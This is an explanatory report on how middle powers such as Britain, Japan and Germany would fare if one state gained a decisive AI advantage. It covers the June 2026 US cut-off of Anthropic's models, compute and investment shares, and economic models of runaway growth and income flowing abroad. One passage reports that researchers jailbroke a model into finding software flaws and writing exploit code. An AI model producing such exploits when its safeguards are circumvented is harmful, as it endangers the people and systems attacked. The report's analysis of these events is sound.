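# The position of middle powers if one state gains a decisive AI advantage

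## Middle powers, decisive AI advantage and today's dependence

In writing about artificial intelligence (AI), a middle power is a state that has substantial wealth and a capable government but cannot build the most advanced AI systems on its own. Examples include Britain, Japan, South Korea, Germany, Canada and India. The United States and China can both build such systems. The leading state is the country whose companies or government hold the most capable AI, which is currently the United States.

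If this lead grew until nobody could contest it, or if China overtook the US and then pulled away in the same manner, the consequences for everyone else would depend on economics, military force and how far a much stronger state keeps its promises. Nobody can yet settle much of this by observation, but a small part of it has happened in public. In June 2026 the US government cut foreigners off from two of the best AI models in the world, then restored access for most of them within three weeks.

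### The June 2026 cut-off

The American company Anthropic kept its model Claude Mythos Preview from the general public because it was so good at finding security flaws in software. From early April, about 50 organisations could use it to check their own code through Project Glasswing. On 2 June, the company offered places to about 150 more organisations in more than fifteen countries, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Free Press Journal's *Anthropic brings its most powerful Mythos AI model to India* lists India, Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea among these countries. Many of the new organisations worked in fields such as power, water and healthcare, and Anthropic estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

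On 9 June, Anthropic released two successors that share one underlying model. Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, went to the public, while Mythos 5, which had fewer, went to a small number of Glasswing partners. On 12 June, the US government issued an export control directive requiring Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Older models such as Claude Opus 4.8 stayed available. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the order as the first known use of US export control powers on a particular frontier model.

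The US government cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports the company's understanding that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting round the model's safeguards. Anthropic's later post, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers. They had prompted Fable 5 into identifying several software vulnerabilities and writing code that showed how to exploit one of them.

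Anthropic complied but objected. It argued that the jailbreak was narrow, that other public models could find the same flaws, and that no company could release a new model if the government recalled models on such grounds. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but said this should happen through a transparent process set out in statute, which had not been followed here. Much of the public account of the government's reasoning comes from Anthropic, an interested party, and should be treated with some caution. Anthropic's later tests do offer specific evidence, however. Less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, identified the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tried could reproduce the exploit.

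OpenAI faced a milder restriction of the same kind. On 26 June it announced GPT-5.6 and, at the government's request, gave it only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The Stack's *OpenAI releases our strongest model yet* cites a Bloomberg report that there were 20 partners. OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from users, cyber defenders and "global partners who need them".

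Both restrictions ended soon afterwards. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, the government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back worldwide from 1 July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the government cleared GPT-5.6 a week later, with a public launch on 9 July. Mythos 5 returned more slowly, and to US organisations first. A set of them regained access after an approval on 26 June, while Anthropic was still working with the government on access for international partners when the controls were lifted. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the model's current successor as open only to vetted cyberdefenders and life scientists.

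In allied countries, politicians from different parties reacted strongly. Shamir (2026), in *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*, lists Gabriel Attal and Jordan Bardella in France and Geert Wilders in the Netherlands among those who called for "AI sovereignty", meaning national control over the AI a country relies on. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) treated the order as a step towards making such cut-offs normal practice. Brookings' *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes* argues that the order also badly damaged the US government's own strategy of selling American AI abroad as a complete package, because it fed the distrust that already drove foreign governments to look elsewhere.

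### What would make a lead decisive

Frontier AI means the most capable systems that exist at a given time, such as Fable 5 in June 2026. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do, a standard that stays fixed as systems improve. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best humans in almost every field.

Writers on the subject describe the power of states with a separate term, *decisive strategic advantage*, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). It means a lead in technology and other means large enough to allow complete world domination. A country could have the best AI, the richest companies and the strongest air force in the world and still fall well short of it. The definition concerns what the holder could do, so a state might have such an advantage and still leave its neighbours alone.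 Their independence would then depend on its restraint. The advantage is also relative, because an AI system that would be decisive against an unprepared world might not be decisive against one with working defences.

Leads in most technologies shrink as others copy them. People who expect a lead in AI to grow until it is decisive usually argue that AI can do AI research. On this argument, a company whose models can carry out much of its research will improve them faster, and the improved models will do the research better, leading to further improvements. Rapid progress of this kind is called an *intelligence explosion*.

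A hypothetical example shows how the loop affects a lead. Suppose one country is six months ahead of another, and its research becomes five times as fast once its AI passes some threshold. By the time the follower reaches the same threshold six months later, the leader has made thirty months' worth of progress at the old pace. If the follower then speeds up in the same way, it is still six months behind, but the gap between the two countries' systems is five times as large as before. An important remaining question is whether six months with that larger lead is long enough for the leader to do anything irreversible.

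Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, argues in *The AI Balance of Power* that the middle powers will never catch up if model development continues to need colossal amounts of energy, computing power and capital, and if advanced models can be used in AI development so that systems rapidly improve themselves. Segal reports that many leaders of the top AI companies believe models will keep improving at a predictable rate as they get more data and computing power. If they are right, Segal thinks superintelligence could arrive within three to five years. Other researchers are more sceptical, and Segal expects progress to require new breakthroughs and to run into unforeseen bottlenecks.

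Computing power is an obvious candidate for such a bottleneck. Even a million automated researchers would need chips to run their experiments. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out that the top companies have been growing partly by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Once they hold most of them, they can grow no faster than total chip production, and the industry's capital spending is already close to $1 trillion a year. This is a good reason to doubt a runaway, but a weaker reason to doubt a lasting lead, because better algorithms get more out of the same chips, and if chips limit everybody, the country that owns most of them is still ahead.

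The other main doubt is whether rivals can copy the leader's advances. A reposted essay, Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), describes a split between those who expect rivals to imitate each breakthrough quickly and those who expect catching up to become slower and costlier. So far, history supports the first view. One method of imitation is *distillation*, training a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) describes it as almost certain that Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek used distillation to close much of the gap with American models. But distillation requires access to the stronger model, so a leading state that kept its best systems at home, as the US briefly did in June, would also prevent rivals from distilling them.

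So the dispute is about how fast the frontier moves and how far it stays ahead of what others can get. In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Carnegie Endowment, 2026), Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil use the term "frontier premium" for how much better the top models are than the free or low-cost ones anyone can get. If progress is fast and the premium is large, the US would have both the means and the motive to ration access, and they see the events of June 2026 as an early sign of this.

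### Who holds what in late 2026

Most of the world's AI computing power, or *compute*, is in the United States. According to a 27 October 2026 update to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which uses customs records, 72 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up there and about 10 percent in China, counting the chips that China makes itself. All other countries together have the remaining 18 percent or so. An earlier Epoch AI count, for May 2025, put the US share at about three-quarters and China's at 15 percent, but it covered clusters of chips and used a different method, so the two figures do not show that China's share fell. In that earlier count, Germany, Japan and France, all traditional leaders in high-performance computing, had marginal roles. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* expects Europe to hold around 5 percent of the global total in 2031.

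Counting AI compute by location also understates the American position. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and a data centre in Frankfurt or Osaka may well belong to one of them. But the US itself depends on a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, which fabricates almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's yearly survey, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

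Investment follows a similar pattern. Private investors put $285.9 billion into AI in the US in 2025 and $12.4 billion in China, according to *US vs China*, a website that compiles public data. This ratio of 23 to 1 overstates the US lead because it leaves out state funding, which matters more in China. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) offers a better comparison for the middle powers. On 30 July 2026 the European Commission opened a tender for up to seven very large AI data centres, with up to 10 billion euros of public money and the hope of at least 20 billion more from private investors, while five US companies may spend more than $700 billion in 2026 alone.

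Talent is harder to count. Segal reports that China trains close to half of the world's top-tier AI researchers, while the US attracts the most talented ones. BornstarAI's *The AI Divide*, a blog post and so weak evidence, puts the two countries' combined share of top machine-learning researchers at 70 percent. If either figure is roughly right, researchers are spread more evenly than chips. Researchers can also move between countries.

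According to Brookings, South Korea's science ministry used Epoch AI's list of notable models to count 59 from the United States in 2025, 35 from China and eight from South Korea. Four more Korean models joined the list in the first half of 2026. The count weights all models equally, regardless of quality, and Brookings says the Korean ones do not match the best American and Chinese models.

Chinese AI models are quite close to American ones, at least by the measures that are easy to take. *US vs China* gives a gap of 2.7 percentage points between the top American and Chinese models in March 2026, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 points in early 2023. Its sources are the Stanford survey and Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by which answers users prefer. User preference is a weak test of capability, and the March figure predates the release of Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6. In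 early June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, but it did not say which companies or countries.

China is far behind the United States in AI hardware. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the main Chinese maker of AI chips, will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as the American firm Nvidia in 2026, and that this figure could drop to around 1 percent by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory chips. China makes up some of the shortfall with smuggled chips, which provided roughly a third of its AI compute by the end of 2025, according to Epoch's median estimate. The six leading Chinese AI companies together take in about 10 percent as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

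People who think breakthroughs spread by imitation will give more weight to the 2.7 points and conclude that two countries are competing for the lead. The 4 percent will matter more to those who expect AI to do the research, on as many chips as its owner can get, and they will conclude that most of the American lead has yet to appear.

### Interdependence, dependence, vassalage and benefit-sharing

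After June, people described the position of America's allies using terms with different meanings, so it helps to distinguish four conditions.

Two states are *interdependent* when each would suffer if the other stopped dealing with it, as the US and its allies would now. American companies need lithography machines (which print circuits onto chips), optics and memory from Europe, Japan and South Korea, and those countries need American processors, models and cloud services. Some of these are *chokepoints*, meaning they have so few suppliers that withholding them stops the rest of the supply chain. A chokepoint may give the state that controls it *leverage*, the ability to change another state's decision by imposing a large enough cost or withholding a large enough benefit. No state escapes interdependence entirely, and the Bennett School (2026) at Cambridge calls total self-reliance in AI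 an unachievable illusion.

*Dependence* is reliance on something that another state can withdraw and that the user cannot quickly replace. Efforts to reduce dependence can still involve it. Japan's Noetra project, backed by 44 companies and organisations, is building Japanese models for robots and factories, but Brookings notes that it plans to train them on about 27,500 Nvidia processors, which will remain subject to US law.

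*Vassalage* means being formally independent but having to follow a stronger state's wishes on important matters. A vassal keeps its flag, parliament and elections, but checks with the stronger state before deciding anything that state cares about. Some governments might choose this, betting that the state with the AI advantage will look after its friends (the "Vassal's Wager").

*Benefit-sharing* is an arrangement in which the holder of advanced AI shares access, income or technology with others. A state can receive these benefits and still be a vassal, and the arrangement can also create dependence. Anthropic shared a benefit when it opened Mythos Preview to organisations in more than fifteen countries. Ten days later the directive barred foreigners from the successor model, and no foreign partner had an agreement with the US government that prevented this.

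Brookings accepts that middle powers will go on relying on American suppliers and cheap Chinese models. It argues that they need alternative capacity, portability (the ability to move data and software from one provider to another) and bargaining power in enough parts of the system that "a single dependency does not result in political subordination". This implies that dependence becomes subordination when a country has no other source, no way to move, and nothing to trade for better treatment. These are matters of degree, and a country can have workable alternatives for cloud services but not for chips.

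By that test, the June cut-off exposed dependence but fell well short of subordination. Ordinary users of Fable 5 could switch to Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, which were still running, or to Kimi K2.7, which no American order could have switched off in China. Switching was a nuisance, since companies had to find and reroute every internal tool that called the suspended models, but it was possible. Few hospitals, power grids or armed forces yet run on frontier AI. Washington also made no demands of its allies, so they had nothing to obey, as a vassal would.

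Organisations that wanted the strongest cyber-defence tools were in a worse position. OpenAI reported that its new model was competitive with Mythos Preview on one test of exploiting software flaws, so in principle a second supplier had appeared by 26 June. But OpenAI was also American, and the same government had already asked it to limit access, so a second supplier offered little protection against that government's restrictions. The evidence is weakest on allies' bargaining power. Allied leaders protested, but Anthropic's account of how access was restored describes its work with US officials, Amazon and other partners, and does not mention any allied government.

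The damage was small because the next-best models were nearly as good for most purposes, which the Carnegie paper calls a low frontier premium. If Fable 5 had been years ahead of every other model, and ministries and factories had already rebuilt their work around it, Opus 4.8 would not have been a real alternative. The same order would then have given Washington leverage to ask for something in return.

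## Whether an AI lead could become lasting economic dominance

An AI lead would last only if the gap between the leading state and everyone else widened. This could happen without weapons or threats if the leading state's economy grew until every other economy was tiny by comparison. Tom Davidson explores this route to a decisive strategic advantage in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay he describes as speculative. He considers only the economics, not whether other countries would use force to stop the leader.

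### How a larger economy could pull away

Economies have grown roughly exponentially in recent history, doubling their output about every 30 years. If two countries grow at the same rate, their relative size stays fixed. The US economy is about eight times as large as Britain's, and it still would be after a century of equal growth.

Davidson expects AGI to break this pattern because a country could then turn output into workers. Today a rich country can build more factories, but it cannot build more people to staff them. If AI and robots could do all the work, a country could spend its output on more of them, they would produce more output, and the growth rate itself would keep rising. This is called superexponential growth, and Davidson illustrates it with a hyperbola:

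Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is a country's output at the start, t is the number of years since then, and k sets the strength of the feedback. Under this formula, an economy's growth rate at any moment is k times its output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast.

Suppose two blocs that do not trade with each other start with 0.6 and 0.4 of world output, and k is 0.05 a year. At first they grow at ordinary rates of 3 percent and 2 percent a year.

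| Year | Larger bloc's output | Smaller bloc's output | Larger bloc's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 60% |
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 63% |
| 20 | 1.50 | 0.67 | 69% |
| 30 | 6.00 | 1.00 | 86% |
| 33 | 60.00 | 1.18 | 98% |

For twenty years, one bloc's economy looks moderately successful and the other's slightly less so. The smaller bloc never gets poorer, and its output nearly triples by year 33, but its share of world output falls to 2 percent.

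Accelerating growth widens the larger bloc's lead because both blocs follow the same curve, with the smaller one a fixed number of years behind. In Davidson's version, a country 50 percent larger than its rival is about 14 years ahead at today's growth rate of 3 percent. If both economies eventually double every two years, 14 years is seven doublings, which makes the larger economy 128 times the size of the smaller.

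The formula also gives the larger bloc infinite output a third of the way through year 34, which is impossible. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), which deals with AI capabilities but uses the same kind of equation, shows that growth can be faster than exponential without heading for infinity at a fixed date. It heads for infinity only if the time needed for each round of the feedback loop shrinks towards zero. Davidson's argument still holds, because it only requires growth to keep accelerating for long enough to turn a fixed delay into an enormous ratio.

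### Trade and self-sufficiency

Davidson accepts that trade between countries changes this result. When the US and Britain trade extensively, their growth depends on their combined size. The US produces about a quarter of world output, so if it stopped trading while everyone else carried on, the others would form a bloc three times its size and grow faster. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to refuse trade and still outgrow the rest.

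The US might cross that line by itself. Britain's share of world output rose from 1 percent to 8 percent between 1500 and 1900. If American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, the US share would reach about 72 percent. The same relative growth would take China from 20 percent to two-thirds. The analogy is loose because Britain took four centuries and a country that starts at 1 percent has much more room to multiply its share.

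An alliance could pass half of world output sooner than a single state could. Davidson's rounded figures for the US, the EU, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia add up to 50.5 percent, barely a majority. America's partners supply half of that total.

Self-sufficiency is harder because no country makes everything its growth depends on. If the US cut itself off, it would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about lithography machines before it could make more advanced chips. Davidson replies that a leader with more than half of world output could accept the loss. If a sudden break cut every country's output to a third, the leader would still have more than half of what remained. It could also decouple gradually, or threaten a break to negotiate trade terms that let it keep extending its lead. If economies were doubling every year or faster, the losses from a break would also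 be short-lived.

This reply relies on everyone losing about equally. In the worked example, if the break cut only the larger bloc's output to a third, from 0.6 to 0.2, the smaller bloc would pull away instead. A leader that depends on a few foreign suppliers for its chips might well lose more than they do, at least at first.

### Copying the leader

The objection Davidson finds most convincing is technological diffusion, the spread of inventions from the country that made them to countries that copy them. Japan and China grew much faster than the US for parts of the twentieth century because they could adopt technologies that already existed. OpenAI made systems like its o1 model much easier to reproduce when it announced the model with a graph showing that it did better when given more computing power to think. Anyone who can buy a chip or a robot can also take it apart to learn how it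 works.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models the gap between an AI leader and a follower with an equation. Each month the follower closes a fixed fraction of the gap by copying, in addition to the progress it makes through its own research. If that fraction is 5 percent and the leader's research outpaces the follower's by one unit a month, the gap settles at 20 units, where copying offsets the leader's monthly gain. If that gain rises to ten units and the fraction stays the same, the gap settles at 200 units.

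Copying limits a country's lead when progress is steady, but if progress keeps accelerating, copying has to accelerate too. Followers might manage this if they have good AI to help with reverse engineering. A country whose engineers still worked at human speed would finish copying a product long after it had become obsolete.

Davidson nevertheless expects a lot of diffusion by default, because AI would be most valuable in combination with workers, factories and raw materials, and most of these are outside the US. American AI systems might instruct German workers on how to use German machines to build better robots. Those robots would then be in Germany, and so would the next generation that they helped to build. (Who would keep the profits is a separate question.)

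To prevent this, the US government would have to block sales that enrich both the American seller and the American economy, because the buyer's country also learns something from each sale. The June order showed that the government can block such sales overnight. But that order lasted only eighteen days, and the US would need years of such restrictions to outgrow the rest of the world. American companies would oppose them, and Davidson thinks they would also conflict with many Americans' belief in freedom and democracy.

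Two kinds of leader might make the effort anyway. A small group that had seized power in a coup could use obedient AI systems to run the government and stop any trade it disliked. More plausibly, the US and its allies could extend their existing chip export controls to outgrow authoritarian countries, or a Chinese-led bloc could use similar controls against the US and its allies. Davidson thinks the American-led bloc is the most likely case. Japan and Germany would then be on the winning side, at least at first.

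### The risk of setting a precedent

Members of a winning bloc may later be outgrown by their own partners. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy. Fifty-one of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresee this might prefer a rule that prevents anyone from outgrowing anyone else.

Davidson doubts that this would hold a determined leader back. Some groups, such as coup plotters, take such risks, and AI might let groups make binding promises not to split further. Davidson finds two replies most compelling. A shared ideology such as democracy could hold a bloc together, and a single country's government can stop its own citizens from splitting off.

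The reply about governments does not help US allies, because they share no government with the US. By Davidson's figures, the US already makes up almost exactly half of the American-led bloc. With a lead in AI, it would soon have more than half, and could then do to its partners what the bloc had done to everyone else. Those partners would have to rely on shared values or promises.

### Space, and Davidson's conclusion

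A country could also get ahead by taking resources that nobody owns yet. Only about a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that controlled most of the rest would have an overwhelming advantage. Davidson is unsure whether this could create dominance, because a country with 60 percent of world output might manage to take only 60 percent of what is in space, particularly if others saw the danger. But taking these resources could make an existing lead permanent. Growth must eventually reach the limits of technology, and followers would then catch up with a country that had 90 percent of world output, unless it had already taken 90 percent of the solar system.

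Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading AI country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a concerted effort to stop diffusion. The country would need more than half of world output, possibly including its allies' share, and would have to accept being temporarily poorer than it would be under free trade. Davidson leaves open whether any country would do this.

A single company would find the coordination easier but everything else harder. In Davidson's example, a company with $1 trillion of machines and buildings would have to double them every month for nine months to overtake the roughly $400 trillion in the rest of the world. Davidson considers this plausible but unlikely.

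### The RAND model

Davidson's argument treats an economy as a single number. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), from the US research organisation RAND, examines the parts of an economy separately to see which of them could make a lead grow. It defines a decisive economic advantage as a situation in which an early lead reinforces itself until the follower has no realistic way to restore the balance in time to matter. Like "decisive strategic advantage", the term refers to a state's capacity, not its intent.

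The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, and tracks four gaps between them. The technology gap (T) is the difference in how good their technology is. The deployment gap (D) is the difference in how widely they use AI in their economies, and the hardware gap (H) is the difference in the chips, data centres and power available to run AI. The fourth gap is in ordinary capital, such as buildings and machinery. Each gap is a logarithm, so zero means the blocs are equal. The gap in income per person is 0.3 times the capital gap plus 0.7 times the sum of T and D.

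Once any initial head start has faded, the gaps change as follows:

- **Change in T = aT + βD.** If a is negative, the follower catches up by copying. If it is positive, there is an intelligence explosion. β measures how much the leader learns from using AI widely.
- **Change in D = ρT + bD.** Better technology encourages wider use (ρ), while b is always negative because the follower gradually adopts AI too. If D grows larger than H, a further term pushes it back down, since the leader lacks the hardware to run all the AI it wants.
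- **Change in H = μ × income gap + cH.** The richer bloc buys more hardware (μ), and the follower gradually catches up (c, also negative).

Sytsma examines four cases, which differ in whether hardware is plentiful or scarce and whether capital adjusts quickly or slowly. When hardware is plentiful and capital adjusts quickly, the gaps close only if a + b is negative and ab is greater than βρ. This means that catch-up must be stronger than the feedback loop in which use improves the technology and better technology leads to wider use.

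In one illustration, Sytsma sets a and b at −0.2, so each gap would halve in about three and a half years if left alone. But he also sets β and ρ at 0.9. Because βρ (0.81) is greater than ab (0.04), the lead grows even without an intelligence explosion. Sytsma calls this loop the development flywheel.

With scarce hardware and fast capital, the lead can still grow if βμ is greater than a(c + μ). The leader spends its extra income on hardware, runs more AI, learns from it and earns still more. A chip shortage slows everyone at first, but it also protects whoever can afford to buy chips. Slow capital delays the income gap but, where hardware is plentiful, cannot turn a growing lead into a shrinking one.

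### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the values of these parameters, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges and ran the model 4,000 times, simulating 20 years each time. The leader's head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. A run counted as a "DEA-100" if the lead was self-reinforcing and the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's by year 20. If both started with equal incomes, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower to reach that ratio. If such a leader then spent a tenth of its income on hardware, one year of that spending would equal ten years of the follower's entire output.

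| Head start | Capital | Gap closes | Gap widens but stays below 100× | DEA-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
| 3 months | Slow | 23.6% | 37.6% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | Fast | 20.2% | 27.0% | 52.8% |
| 6 months | Slow | 22.2% | 33.0% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | Fast | 20.6% | 22.8% | 56.6% |
| 12 months | Slow | 20.0% | 34.4% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | Fast | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |
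| 24 months | Slow | 20.2% | 21.4% | 58.4% |

A longer head start hardly affects whether the gap closes, but it makes an extreme gap more likely. The word "widens" greatly overstates the gap in the middle column's runs, where the leader is only about 30 percent richer on average by year 20.

Sytsma drew the parameter *a* evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five-eighths of the runs had an intelligence explosion built in, and in this model an intelligence explosion always widens the gap. The top of the range of results also depends on a guess that a quarter of the leader's speed-up in software research would stay out of the follower's reach. The table therefore does not establish a roughly even chance of a hundredfold gap.

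An intelligence explosion was present in 1,942 of the 2,024 DEA-100 runs. Another 80 came from reinvestment in hardware and two from the development flywheel, which usually ran into a hardware shortage as deployment grew. Only about 5 percent of the roughly 1,500 runs without an intelligence explosion ended in a hundredfold gap. In the model, reinvestment alone could produce extreme dominance, but the results are fairly reassuring for a reader who thinks an intelligence explosion is unlikely.

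Leaders also reached the hundredfold gap sooner with an intelligence explosion. In a summary post with the same title, *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma gives a median of about 10 years with an explosion and about 14.5 years without one. The fastest cases with an explosion took three years.

### How much a follower gains by acting early

Sytsma then let the follower respond once the leader was five times as rich. One response, "full-stack denial", restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and slows its research and hardware construction. The other, "ecosystem containment", uses technical standards, procurement rules and similar measures to keep the leader's AI out of other markets. The table gives the share of DEA-100 runs that each response prevented.

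| Response | Strength | With an intelligence explosion | Without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| | Medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| | Strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| | Medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| | Strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

If the follower acted earlier, strong denial prevented about 25 percent of the DEA-100s that involved an intelligence explosion, roughly twice as many as when it acted at the fivefold gap. Sytsma concludes that the timing of a response matters more than its strength, and that waiting for proof therefore makes a response less effective.

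That conclusion needs some qualification. Without an intelligence explosion, strong denial worked about equally well across the earlier starting points, but at the fivefold gap it prevented three times as many DEA-100s as weak denial did, so strength clearly matters there. With an explosion, even early, strong denial failed about three times in four, partly because the simulated policies were mild. Strong denial lowered the parameter *a* by only 0.06, while *a* could be as high as 0.5. A verified halt to the research itself would lower it far more, but Sytsma did not simulate one.

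The model's other assumptions affect its results in different directions. It assumes that AI can replace human workers completely and does what its owners want, although Sytsma finds that relaxing the first assumption would not necessarily prevent a decisive advantage. It also keeps the feedback strengths constant. In reality, followers might copy more intensively as they fall further behind, and a gap that grows without limit in the model would then level off at some large size. The two blocs in the model do not trade goods or services with each other, so the diffusion through trade that Davidson expects enters only indirectly, through the catch-up rates.

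The model leaves out third countries and alliances, which is its most important omission for middle powers. A country such as Canada or South Korea would have to decide whether it belonged to the leader's bloc, the follower's or neither before it could apply any of these numbers to itself.

### Why leads have eroded before

Historical precedent suggests that other states would catch up with an AI leader. Sytsma's summary, *Decisive Economic Advantage*, notes that Britain's monopoly on industrial machinery and America's dominance in semiconductors both faded as others copied the technology, and that Britain lost its lead despite trying to keep it. In January 2025, China's DeepSeek appeared to match leading American models with R1, at a fraction of the cost and despite US export controls.

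Sytsma argues that countries with equally good models will not necessarily have equally strong economies. A country can copy a model and still lack the data centres to run it or the businesses that know how to use it. By the same reasoning, China might gain an economic advantage without having the best models, because it is good at building infrastructure and deploying technology on a large scale.

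Technology has also spread unevenly in the past. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) notes that living standards around the world diverged widely as electrification and the combustion engine spread. It finds a similar pattern in the use of Anthropic's model Claude. Canada used Claude 2.9 times as much as its population would predict, and India 0.27 times as much. One company's users are a narrow sample, but the difference suggests that middle powers might not all fall behind or catch up together.

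Most economists expect AI to raise growth too little for a lead in it to matter much. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists, AI experts and skilled forecasters about the US economy. The median economist expected annual growth of 2.5 percent, and only 3.5 percent in 2050 even if AI surpassed humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Economists gave that rapid scenario a 14 percent chance, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the same title. The economists argued that earlier technologies took decades to raise productivity, that human labour would remain a bottleneck in some sectors, and that power plants and data centres take years to build.

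The survey closed in February 2026, before the release of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, so the 14 percent may already be out of date. The timing matters less for the growth forecasts, because Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy and less about how soon it would arrive. Published estimates differ just as widely. Karger and colleagues cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the near term, and Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate of even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if AI can broadly replace human labour.

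If the US grew at 3.5 percent a year until 2050 while the rest of the world grew at 2.5 percent, its share of world output would rise from 25 percent to about 30 percent, far below Davidson's threshold of half. However, the economists' 80 percent range for growth in the rapid scenario extended to 7 percent. If the US sustained that rate until 2050 and the rest of the world still grew at 2.5 percent, the US share would reach 48 percent.

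The forecast in an earlier RAND paper, *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), falls between the modest and the explosive ones. The paper compares an economy where AI works autonomously with one where it only assists people. The autonomous economy grew 3.8 percentage points a year faster on average, and was about 3.6 times as large as the other by 2045. If only the US had autonomous AI, an advantage of that size would raise its share of world output to about 55 percent. But a few runs with very high growth raise the average, and the median difference of 2.6 points would give the US only about 35 percent. Both figures assume that no other country gets autonomous AI for twenty years.

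## Who would earn the income from AI

Davidson and Sytsma compare countries mainly by what their economies produce, but residents' incomes also depend on who gets paid for that production. A factory in Bavaria might run on software from California and have shareholders in New York. The software fee counts as an import, so Germany's gross domestic product (GDP) excludes it. The dividends count toward German GDP, because the factory earned them in Germany, but not toward German national income. A middle power could therefore host a lot of AI-driven production and keep little of the proceeds.

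### How income could leave a middle power

AI shifts income most directly through wages. If AI can do a job as well as a person, the person's wage cannot stay far above the cost of the AI. In the model in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), the wage of fully replaceable workers equals the price of AI that does the same work, and it falls as the AI improves. Some of the lost wages become other residents' profits if the country makes its own AI, but go abroad if it imports the AI.

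Exports can suffer in the same way. AI can do much of the work in the services Britain specialises in, and a foreign client who can get similar work cheaply from a firm that uses AI will pay a British firm less.

The government then loses revenue, because most rich countries tax work heavily. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) puts the tax on a worker at about a third of labour costs across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. When an employer pays a fee to a foreign AI company, it deducts the fee from its taxable profit. British customers of a company such as OpenAI usually sign with its Irish subsidiary or its American parent, so Britain collects little corporate tax on the seller's income either.

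Wossnig simulates a country like Britain that automates most of its work with imported AI. In the long run about 13 percent of its output leaves every year as licence fees. The foreign owner spends this income on British companies and ends up with about 70 percent of the country's capital. Some taxes slow this down much more than others:

| Policy | Revenue from capital and AI, % of output | Foreign share of capital |
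|---|---|---|
| No special tax | 0.0 | 69% |
| 15% tax on income from robots | 1.5 | 64% |
| 10% levy on AI revenue | 3.7 | 51% |
| 30% tax on licence fees leaving the country, paid out to residents | 4.0 | 40% |

The robot tax is easy to collect, because robots have to be in the country where they work, but it does not cover the licence fee. A tax on outgoing fees or a levy on digital revenue would cover it, but both are harder to introduce. Tax treaties usually cap taxes on outgoing fees well below 30 percent, and Britain's existing 2 percent levy on digital revenue has already caused disputes with the United States.

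The 13 percent follows almost directly from Wossnig's assumption that the AI owner keeps a quarter of the value added in cognitive work. Cognitive work is about half of the economy, so the owner's fee comes to about an eighth of output. He considers this conservative, and in his more extreme runs the fee approaches half of output. But the AI companies were still losing money when he wrote, and competition could push the fee down. The 70 percent also depends on a simplification. The model has no trade in goods, so the foreign owner can only spend its fees on British assets. If it bought British goods instead, Britain would still lose the income but would keep more of its companies.

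Inequality within Britain is lower in this model than it would be if the AI had British owners, because the people who gain most live elsewhere. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) also argues that, in any economy behind the frontier, sending AI income abroad can narrow the gaps between residents, but only by leaving them with less in total. A British government that looked only at inequality statistics could miss this loss.

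### A German factory with American AI

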